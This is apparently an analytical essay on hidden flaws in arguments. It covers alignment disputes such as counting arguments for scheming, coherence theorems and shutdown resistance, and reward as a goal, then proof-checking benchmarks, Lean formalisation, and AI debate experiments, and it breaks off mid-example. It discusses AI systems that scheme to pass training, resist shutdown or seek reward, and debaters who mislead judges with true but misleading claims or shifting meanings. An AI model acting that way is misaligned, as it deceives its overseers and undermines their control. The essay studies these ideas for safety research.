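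Hubinger also asked his critics to find the faulty step in a short argument about fitting points that lie on a straight line. The argument is that there is only one way to implement the line and many ways to memorise the points, so memorising gets more total weight. Belrose and Pope's reasoning implies that the inference is the mistake. Hubinger thinks the inference is fine but the first claim is false, because many different programs produce the same line. Capable readers disagree about which step is wrong even when every step is written out, as it is here. Hubinger also conceded that nobody understands the parameter space of real networks well enough to do the count he considers correct.

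It is unclear what the argument's defenders originally meant to count. When Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) repeated the objection, a commenter replied that the people best known for the argument do not endorse counting functions. The commenter allowed that these people might have been counting functions without realising it and might now be rationalising.

Later readers did not settle the matter. One reviewer on the forum rated Belrose and Pope's essay +9, then cut this to +1 after reading a comment by Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argued that a capable enough system could do well in training with any goal at all, since it could scheme and give the right answers. He also argued that counting arguments do not predict overfitting, because a simpler specification leaves more parameters free and so gets more weight. The reviewer still wondered what counting contributed to the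 argument. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can confidently guess that it is close to 60%. Once we weight possibilities by how plausible they are, the weights alone may determine the conclusion.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) reopens the question with a paradox due to Joseph Bertrand, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference. It is 1/2 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord perpendicular to the radius there, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and the same is true of "most goals" until someone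 specifies how training selects a goal.

A commenter answered that nearly every reasonable way of spreading probability over goals assigns very little to friendly ones, unless we put friendliness in by hand. The essay's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but legs are common because natural selection favours them. We do not know how hard it is to build a training process that favours harmless systems in this way. The two ended up fairly close, with the author agreeing that counting gives some evidence and the commenter agreeing that almost all of the work is finding out how training changes the odds.

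### Agents that nobody can exploit

Many writers on AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because an agent that does anything else will end up worse off by its own standards. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability, and takes the option with the highest total. For example, an agent that rates a holiday at 10, a dinner at 6 and nothing at 0 would choose a guaranteed dinner over a coin toss between the holiday and nothing, since the toss has an expected utility of only 5.

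Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, writes the argument out in three lines, and notes that people who use it typically go on to something like a fourth:

1. Coherence theorems state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.
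4. Such agents are likely to seek power and resources, and to fight back if people try to shut them down.

A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

Thornley mentions that people have challenged the argument in many ways, but his own objection is that line 1 is false. The best-known theorem cited for line 1, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not mention dominated strategies. Other cited theorems concern an agent's degrees of belief and place no limits on its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does mention dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

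Completeness, one of the four axioms, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that always chooses when it has to can still violate this axiom, because it can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be no closer to choosing when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

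Philosophers have used money pump arguments to try to show that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it might swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might then swap the album for the egg. It would now have the egg without the dollar, which is worse than what it started with.

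Thornley replies that the agent need not make both swaps. It could follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has turned down. It would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album, because it has already given up the egg and the dollar. He argues that this policy protects the agent against every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can predict its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but those for the other three assume completeness.

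Some replies were about the word "theorem". One commenter on Thornley's post called its title "straightforwardly wrong" because the theorems he discusses are real theorems. Another preferred a looser definition from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a coherence theorem links not shooting yourself in the foot, in some sense, to having some coherent property. Thornley answered that people can use the term however they like, but that anyone who asserts line 1 is still mistaken.

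A better reply is that it is reasonable to expect completeness. One commenter asked for a concrete example of a highly capable and economically useful system that has preferential gaps and does not behave foolishly. To refute line 1, Thornley only has to show that an agent with preferential gaps could avoid exploitation. To make a forecast, we would also want to know whether training tends to produce agents that remember what they have turned down and act on it. We can't learn this from the theorems or from his policy.

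Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had earlier objected to a different part of the argument, the move from line 3 to line 4. He pointed out that we can describe any behaviour as maximising utility. For example, a machine that only swallows coins maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to the history of the universe in which it does exactly that, and 0 to every other history. But we have no reason to expect this machine to fight anyone who unplugs it. If line 3 is true of every machine, line 4 does not follow from it.

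One answer to Shah is that his point depends on treating whole histories of the universe as outcomes. If the outcomes are things like money or energy, the theorems exclude some behaviour, so they may still be informative. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, but for a weaker conclusion than line 3. The force could be real but too weak to determine behaviour, so someone who accepts her conclusion still has to ask how strong it is.

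Shah and Thornley seem to contradict each other, since line 1 can't be false if every agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. But Shah represents what an agent does, while Thornley represents what it prefers, including gaps in its preferences. A reader who overlooks this difference could equivocate, accepting line 3 because it is trivially true of behaviour and then reading line 4 as if it followed from a substantial claim about preferences. Neither critic describes the fault this way.

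### Does a trained system want reward?

In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, score its actions with a number called reward, and adjust the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. It is natural to ask what a very capable system of this kind would do to get more reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, thinks that this question already assumes too much. The reasoning he opposes goes roughly like this:

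1. Reinforcement learning makes a system better at getting reward.
2. So a sufficiently capable system will have reward as its goal.
3. A system with this goal would choose reward without the task over the task without reward.
4. So, if it could, it would take control of whatever produces the reward and neglect the task.

Turner does not dispute line 1. Line 3 is close to his definition of a "reward optimizer", an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward over the rewarded activity. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and receive no reward. The dispute is therefore about line 2.

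Turner's case rests on what the training algorithm does. In the simplest version, a network chooses between two actions, and one parameter θ sets the probability of the first action at p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If θ is 0, then p is 50%. When the network takes the first action and receives reward R, the algorithm adds R(1 − p) to θ (with a learning rate of 1). With a reward of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and p to about 62%. With a reward of 2, θ rises to 1 and p to about 73%. Reward determines how far the parameter moves, but the network never needs to represent reward. Turner describes reward as chiseling patterns of thought into a network. He concludes that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

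An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2023), which a commenter brought up in the discussion of counting arguments, gives him some support. The researchers trained a system to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand edge. The system learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, so a system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training. When the researchers moved the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes, the system learned to collect it. The experiment does not test whether a more capable system would pursue reward itself, because collecting the coin and getting the reward still went together.

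The arithmetic also supports a weaker conclusion than Turner's, because it shows only that a network could end up without reward as its goal, not that it will. One sympathetic commenter made the narrower claim that current methods do not necessarily produce a system that tries to maximise reward. Turner himself narrowed the scope on 18 September 2023, adding a note that his essay is about model-free policy gradient methods. These adjust a network directly, as in the example above, without having it plan ahead using a model of the world.

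Other systems do plan in this way. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward has reward as its target in a fairly plain sense. One critic cited DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its environment, as a step toward such agents. The same critic complained that Turner's essay had attacked a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, even though Bostrom's book says he had algorithms other than policy gradient methods in mind. If that is right, Turner's note makes his own claim more accurate but does not count against Bostrom's.

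In the discussion of *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, a participant admitted having been imprecise about the difference between a policy, which is the trained network, and an agent. The difference matters because a developer could build an agent that searches for reward around a network that does not. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes goals as target states from goals as success metrics. Reward can be the metric that training improves without being a state that the system tries to bring about. This is clearest in a system that stops learning when its developers release it, because it still chooses actions to reach its targets but reward no longer changes it.

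If these distinctions are right, the framing fault that Turner alleges is also an equivocation on "goal". Line 2 follows easily from line 1 if a system's goal is whatever measure its training improves, but line 3 requires the other meaning, in which the system itself cares about the measure.

Of the four disputes, this one is the closest to agreement. In 2023, Carlsmith treated the pursuit of reward as one of several possibilities, alongside systems that want what the developers reward, systems that want something closely correlated with it, and schemers. A commenter in a later discussion concluded that a model-free algorithm may produce something that optimises reward and a model-based one may produce something that does not, which leaves open how often either happens.

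### Evolution as a guide to training

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, wrote in 2022 of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. The argument for expecting such a jump often appeals to human evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, summarises it before attacking it, and we can write his summary as four lines:

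1. Natural selection slowly produced human minds, which improve their own capabilities much faster than natural selection does.
2. Human capabilities then exploded within a tiny part of evolutionary history.
3. SGD is also a slow process, and it will create something inside an AI system that gains capabilities much faster than SGD can add them.
4. So the capabilities of AI systems will explode too.

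Pope grants that something like line 2 happened, but he explains it by a feature of evolution that AI training lacks. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to him, quotes the central steps of his argument. Animals in each generation carry out many billions of learning steps during their lives. When they die, all of that learning is lost, and natural selection changes the traits of the species only slightly. Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture. Pope thinks human progress was so sudden because culture ended an enormous waste. Developers do not erase what a network has learned after every step of SGD, so an AI system has no comparable waste to end.

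This puts the fault in the comparison. Someone could accept lines 1 and 2 as history, and the description of SGD as a slow process, without seeing the difference that Pope considers decisive, because none of the four lines mentions what happens to learning at death.

The reply that quotes Pope disputes his history. It calls part of his essay misleading about evolution, though the reply's title makes only the weaker claim that we know too little about what happened with culture. It is too strong to say that everything an animal learns dies with it, since young chimpanzees, for instance, learn to use tools by watching their elders. If other species had some culture and their capabilities did not explode, the end of the waste may only partly explain why ours did, and the rest of the explanation might apply to AI. This weakens Pope's reason for rejecting line 3 but does not restore the line.

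*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* challenges the standard he applies. It argues that being able to fully explain one development in human history is no reason to stop using evolution as evidence about anything else. If we discarded every comparison whose mechanism we understood and which did not carry over directly to AI, we would discard most or all arguments from similar cases. That seems right as an objection to a general ban, but it gives less support to line 3, because once we know why something happened in one case, it is reasonable to ask whether the same cause is present in the other.

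Pope's essay won first prize in a competition run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The reply about culture appeared partly because its author thought the prize gave a misleading account too much visibility. A prize shows that some careful judges found an objection persuasive, but it does not establish that the objection is correct.

Pope has used evolution as a comparison himself. In their 2024 essay, Belrose and Pope wrote that evolution and SGD face the same easy problem of producing systems that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to encounter. A commenter found this remarkable, given that fertility had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but in modern conditions many people choose not to. Pope's use of evolution here is consistent with his earlier essay, since the comparison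 might be good for one question and bad for another. But it means neither side can dismiss the other's use of evolution merely because it is an analogy.

Yudkowsky and Soares later used the evolution analogy to support a different conclusion, that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to them, calls their case "more of an extended metaphor than an argument" and says they do not clearly lay out their premises or offer a theory that data could refute. If this is fair, a critic has to write the missing premises before checking them, and defenders can then say that the critic wrote the wrong ones. Hubinger made much the same complaint about the counting argument.

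### An ordinary step error

The dispute about coherence theorems also contains a classroom-type error. Thornley traces the claim in line 1 of that argument to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, he ignored completeness, and so he confused a lack of cycles with transitivity and thought that every transitive relation is a total order, which puts everything in a single ranking.

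This is false, and the ancestor relation is a counterexample. The relation is transitive, because if Anna is an ancestor of Ben and Ben is an ancestor of Clara, then Anna is an ancestor of Clara. It has no cycles, because nobody is their own ancestor. But it doesn't rank two sisters, because neither is the other's ancestor. Similarly, the agent with the egg and the album prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and its strict preferences contain no cycle, but they don't rank the album. A reader can establish this from the definitions, without knowing what Omohundro meant or how AI systems will turn out.

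As Thornley writes it, line 1 of the coherence argument is a step error too, because it is a stated premise that he considers false. But many of the writers he criticises were vague about which theorems they meant. A reader who meets a passing reference to "coherence theorems" has no particular statement to check, and so does not see that the assumption of completeness is missing. Whether this fault lies in a step therefore depends on whose version of the argument is being read.

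That didn't make it quick to find. Thornley observes that readers only had to look up what the cited theorems say, and that the error still seems to have gone uncorrected for more than a decade. The other objections took between a few months and several years:

| Argument | Earlier statement | Objection | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting schemers | Carlsmith, November 2023 | Belrose and Pope, February 2024 | 3 months |
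| Unexploitable agents | Omohundro, 2007 | Thornley, February 2023 | 15 years |
| Wanting reward | Bostrom, 2014 | Turner, 2022 | 8 years |
| Evolution | Soares, 2022 | Pope, April 2023 | Under a year |

These intervals are rough, because they depend on which versions of the argument and the objection we count. If we start from the version of the counting argument that Mark Xu gave in 2020, the first interval is more than three years. But if we count Carlsmith's own doubts as the objection, the argument and the objection appeared in the same report. We also date each objection by when it was published, and others may have thought of it earlier.

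### Why four cases can't give a rate

This section includes these four arguments because each has a disputed definition, assumption, framing or analogy. They show that such disputes happen among people who know the subject well, and that a dispute can last for years. They cannot show what share of alignment arguments have flaws outside the steps, because four such cases could come from a set of ten arguments or a set of a thousand.

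Public disputes are also an unusual sample. Authors can fix false lines that they or their colleagues notice in a draft, so step errors may be more common than published critiques suggest. But nobody writes a critique of an omission they haven't noticed. These two effects distort the comparison in opposite directions, and we do not know which is larger. People also write long replies to arguments they think matter, and an argument is more likely to keep circulating if its faults are hard to locate.

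The classification is open to challenge. Any of the four critics might be wrong, in which case the argument has no flaw at the point they dispute. A strict checker could also mark line 4 of the counting argument and line 2 of the reward argument as bad inferences, where this account finds an unstated weighting and a framing. To estimate how often the disputed point lies outside the steps, someone would have to sample alignment arguments without looking at how people had criticised them. Several reviewers would then have to record independently where they think each fault lies, so that their agreement could be measured.

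## How well people and models find errors in mathematical proofs

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions that share a border have different colours. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years, until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that one step fails.

### Kempe's two swaps

Every flat map has a region with five neighbours or fewer. Kempe set such a region aside and assumed that the rest of the map had a four-colouring, which is legitimate in an argument that works up from small maps to large ones. He then had to colour the missing region. If its neighbours use only three colours, it can have the fourth. If they use all four, part of the map must be recoloured to free one.

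Kempe recoloured the map using what mathematicians now call Kempe chains. A red-green chain consists of a red region and every red or green region that we can reach from it without passing through another colour. We can swap red and green throughout the chain without spoiling the colouring, because every region that borders the chain is blue or yellow.

The hardest case has five neighbours. Suppose they are blue, red, yellow, green and red, in that order around the missing region. Kempe's argument then goes roughly like this:

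1. If no blue–yellow chain joins the blue neighbour to the yellow one, swap blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour. That neighbour turns yellow, and blue is free. If no blue–green chain joins the blue neighbour to the green one, do the same with blue and green.
2. Otherwise both chains exist. The blue–yellow chain and the missing region together form a ring, which separates the first red neighbour from the green one. So we can swap red and green in the chain that starts at the first red neighbour, and it turns green.
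3. In the same way, the blue–green chain separates the second red neighbour from the yellow one. So we can swap red and yellow in the chain that starts at the second red neighbour, and it turns yellow.
4. No neighbour is red any more, so colour the missing region red.

Line 2 is correct, and line 3 would be correct if we had skipped line 2. But the blue–yellow and blue–green chains can cross at a blue region, and then the swap in line 2 may turn some green regions in the blue–green chain red. This breaks the chain that line 3 relies on as a barrier, so the second swap can turn the yellow neighbour red.

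In 1896, Charles Jean de la Vallée-Poussin reached the same conclusion as Heawood, with a map of only 15 regions. The four-colour theorem is true, so in Lakatos's terms these maps are local counterexamples. Heawood used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the first correct proof for four colours in 1976, with the help of a computer.

The error Heawood found had gone unreported for eleven years, about as long as some of the alignment arguments discussed above went without a published objection. Even an exact error can therefore take years to find. Once found, though, it is easier to confirm than an error in an alignment argument, because anyone who doubts Heawood can take a suitable map, carry out the two swaps, and see two regions with a common border turn the same colour.

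### Marking the first wrong step

Kempe's proof is a single case, so it doesn't show how often readers miss errors like his. Researchers began to measure this partly because language models often reach a correct final answer through incorrect steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) studied models that score each step of a solution instead of only its answer. ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) directly tests whether a model can locate an error. The model reads a solution and gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Most ProcessBench problems ask for a single final answer, and about 10% are open-ended.

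Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to much harder material in *Hard2Verify*. They took 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Graders, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, marked every step and had the official solutions to consult. Three rounds of human review followed. The work took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

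The graders marked 780 steps as wrong, but these are not all separate errors, because the graders also failed any step that depended on an earlier mistake. In the proof that 1 = 2, they would have failed lines 6 and 7 as well as line 5. A solution with mostly correct steps can still be wrong because of a single error. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

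Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers. Their main score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct items a checker accepts and the share of wrong items it catches. For example, a checker that accepts 90% of the correct items and catches 60% of the wrong ones scores 72, and one that accepts everything scores 0. In the last column of the table, a checker gets credit for a flawed solution only if it correctly identifies the flawed step.

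| Checker | Is each step correct? | Is the whole solution correct? | Which step fails first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Even in mathematics, these models were better at recognising that a solution was wrong than at finding its first error. GPT-5's score for locating the error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when the researchers asked it to judge every step and took the first step it rejected as the location, still well below its 89.5 for judging whole solutions. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

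The weakest checkers accept nearly every solution. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, and its accuracies on flawless and flawed solutions averaged 49.4%, which implies that it passed about 98% of the flawless solutions and located the error in about 1% of the flawed ones. The same model scored 58 on ProcessBench, so success on easier problems poorly predicted success on this test.

A mid-sized model wrongly accepted a proof that divided a problem into cases and left one out. The graders could mark that step as wrong and name the missing case, because a proof by cases has to cover every case and the problem determines what the cases are. In an ordinary argument, an omission would be a flaw outside the steps.

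With longer reasoning, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B improved its score at judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9, but a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts brought no meaningful gain. The earlier calculation, in which a second reader helped a good deal, assumed that readers make mistakes independently and that only one of them has to notice the error. Repeated attempts by the same model may miss the same errors, and a majority vote discards an error that only one attempt finds.

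All of these scores measure agreement with the graders, so if the graders shared a mistake, a model that noticed it would lose points. Giving the graders official solutions makes such mistakes less likely, but informal arguments have no official solutions.

### GPT-5 and five new conjectures

Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, tested whether a model could prove simple conjectures that nobody had proved before, unlike competition problems, which have known answers. They wrote five conjectures in their own field, submodular maximisation, which studies how to choose the best set of items when some items are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A computer and a tablet are an example, because their uses overlap. They gave GPT-5 a short description of each problem and one or two relevant papers, but did not tell it what they conjectured.

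GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five problems, and Feldman and Karbasi could point to the lines that needed repair. In the second problem, GPT-5 had to show that after a certain number of rounds, an algorithm's result falls short of the best possible value by at most a fraction ε. In the simplest version, with ε = 0.1, its formula gives four rounds, and each round at least halves the shortfall. Its proof then claims that

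(1/2)⁴ ≤ e⁻² ≤ 0.1.

In decimals this is 0.0625 ≤ 0.135 ≤ 0.1, and the second inequality is false. But 0.0625 is less than 0.1, so the proof works once we delete the middle term.

In the third problem, GPT-5 wrote that a function F is zero at the origin because it is never negative. That shows only that F is at least zero there, which turned out to be enough for the proof. GPT-5 also seemed to confuse the "weak" property that Feldman and Karbasi had defined with a different property that one of the supplied papers called weak. This resembles the slip between two senses of "pursue goals", but here a reader could compare the two definitions because both were written down.

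The second problem also included a conjecture that turned out to be wrong. Feldman and Karbasi had conjectured that an algorithm would need to exceed its constraint by a factor that shrinks as a parameter p grows, but GPT-5 derived a factor that grows with p. They agreed that this made more sense, since larger values of p allow more difficult constraints.

GPT-5 failed on the last two problems, which both required combining ideas from different proofs. For the fifth, it proposed the algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind but analyzed it incorrectly. They report that both proofs looked plausible and even convincing at first, and that only a detailed examination revealed "deep flaws". The fifth problem was harder than they had expected, and they no longer have a clear conjecture for it.

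Five problems and one model are a small sample, which Feldman and Karbasi attribute to the time it took to check each proof. OpenAI had similar trouble with First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems for which mathematicians already had unpublished solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The company thought that at least five of its model's ten attempts were probably correct, but another that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

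### What Lean certifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. AI companies mostly use one called Lean for this work. An author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a programming language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows. Kempe could not have formalized his argument in Lean, because he would have had to prove that the blue–green chain survives the first swap.

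If Lean accepts a proof, then, barring a bug in Lean itself, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. Lean does not check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting one natural number from another in Lean must give a natural number, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning in Lean without any warning.

A typing mistake can make the assumptions in a formal problem statement contradict each other. Suppose a problem concerns two functions, f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, where a and b differ. If someone types f instead of g in the second definition, then f(x) equals both ax + b and bx + a for every x. Setting x to 0 gives b = a, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the proof checker Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion. OpenAI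 once published a Lean proof of an algebra exercise that had f in place of g. When a reader pointed this out, one of the people behind the proof replied that the statement had become much easier than the original, but that the proof was still valid for the statement as shown.

### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved problem 124 in Lean without human help.

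In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn opened in 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that before anyone got excited, someone who knew the Erdős problems needed to confirm that the formal statement was right. The mathematician Terence Tao later explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result. Nobody noticed this until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the problem and it found a proof within hours.

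Alexeev, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on Bloom's website. If he was right, the formalisation was sound and the error was already in the English statement. Aristotle proved the problem as written, which was weaker than the one Erdős had apparently meant.

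Tao could call the hypothesis "omitted" because Erdős had included it in a third paper. Without that paper, it would be much harder to tell whether Erdős had made a slip or had asked an easy question without realising it. Aristotle's proof exposed the mistake, and a sudden, short solution to an old problem is a good reason to reread the problem's statement.

We cannot tell from one case how common such mistakes are. Google DeepMind maintains *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of more than 2,600 mathematical statements in Lean, about 1,000 of them open research conjectures. It asks contributors to report and correct wrong formalisations. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, describes checking research proofs in ordinary language as extremely labour-intensive, so for its own test on 68 open Erdős problems it accepts only Lean proofs of a conjecture or its negation.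 The answers can then be scored automatically, but someone must first formalise all 68 statements correctly.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that its model had formalised the argument for each result in Lean. On 6 October 2026, the company published a much larger and less thoroughly checked set of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that it was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them.

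OpenAI also said that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and promised to correct problems quickly, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had been formalised.

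The warning proved justified on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery to an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts. Someone found the exact error among hundreds of papers in less than 24 hours, whereas Kempe's error took 11 years to find. We can't infer how many errors remain, because nobody has read all of the other manuscripts with the same care.

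Lean would have rejected a formal version of the argument with the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and clarifying what some of the manuscripts claimed and which hypotheses they needed. Lean can't make those clarifications, because an author has to decide what to claim before there is a statement to formalise.

Some of the manuscripts were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Having a person check each step of such a proof is not much use, even if no steps are missing. Lean can check a formal version that no human can follow, but mathematicians would then know that the result is true without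 understanding why.

### What remains after a formal check

A formal check rules out errors in a proof's steps, but it doesn't establish that the statement is the intended one. Mathematics can therefore also have flaws in definitions and framing, but these are confined to a small part of the text. A proof may run to hundreds of pages, while the statement and the relevant definitions are usually much shorter, and an expert can compare them with earlier papers, as Tao did. Most mathematicians still publish proofs in ordinary language, where both kinds of error remain possible.

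Lean would help much less with an informal alignment argument. An author could easily formalise the three-line argument about shutdown by entering its first two lines as assumptions, and Lean would immediately accept the conclusion. This would rule out equivocation within the formal argument, because "pursues goals" would have to be the same term in both lines. But Lean would accept the argument on both the weak reading of that term, under which the second assumption is false, and the strong reading, under which nobody has established the first.

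## What debate experiments found about flaws that judges cannot locate

Unlike Lean, an opponent might be able to show a reader which premise of an informal argument to distrust. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate a question and rewarding the one that a human judge picks as the winner. They wanted a way to reward correct answers to questions that are too hard for the judge to answer alone.

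### One branch of a large argument

The judge in such a debate does not have to read the whole argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one AI system has written a large software change and a second looks for faults in it. The second system objects to one function. The first defends the function by going through what it does, and the second narrows its objection to a single library call. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

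This can save a lot of work. Suppose an argument has 1,000 main steps, and each rests on 1,000 smaller steps that a person could check, for a million small steps in all. In a debate, the first debater lists the 1,000 main steps, and the opponent picks the one it thinks is wrong. The first debater then lists the 1,000 smaller steps under that one, and the opponent picks again. The first debater has written 2,000 steps, and the judge checks one. If the opponent wanted to win and knew where to look, it picked the weakest step, so a judge who finds that step sound has some reason to trust the steps nobody checked.

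This reasoning fails if the opponent does not know where the error is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an opponent who knows only that one of the main steps is wrong has to check the substeps of all of them, which again means checking a million steps. The early theorems about debate avoided this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Physics debates between people

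In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones about a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The first judges, recruited online, often paid too little attention or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who got five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges were careful but still found the physics hard.

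Dishonest debaters at first avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers introduced a fixed format. Each debater states a set of claims, either may object to the other's claims, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

This format allowed a different trick, in which a dishonest debater made claims that were each true but together suggested something false. The honest debater had to choose one claim to attack, and none of them was wrong. In such a debate, the honest debater could not expose the flaw in the comparison of two training methods that are both too dangerous to use. To address this, the researchers added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can choose to continue the debate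 on that question and explain why the true claims are misleading.

Dishonest debaters also exploited ambiguous language. For example, a debater could say that capable AI systems pursue goals, and wait to see which premise of the shutdown argument the opponent attacks before choosing a weak or strong sense of "pursue goals". The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later question the copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate. The copy either commits to one meaning or gives an answer that the opponent can quote as a contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so in the human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

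Misleading implication and ambiguity are flaws outside the steps of an argument, and it is encouraging that changes to the debate rules could deal with them. The changes let the honest debater point out that the claims mislead or that a word has changed its meaning, but the debater still has to notice the problem first. Both changes would miss an omission that neither debater had thought of. Barnes and Christiano present them as solutions but give no win rates, so it is hard to know how reliably they worked.

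### A false step that neither side can find

The third problem, the obfuscated argument, is a step error. A long argument has a false conclusion and at least one false step. Both debaters know the argument contains an error, but neither knows which steps are false.

The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater relies on a primality test, which can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is actually 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without using its factors, 7 and 13.

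The honest debater's argument about RSA-2048 is:

1. A certain lemma is true.
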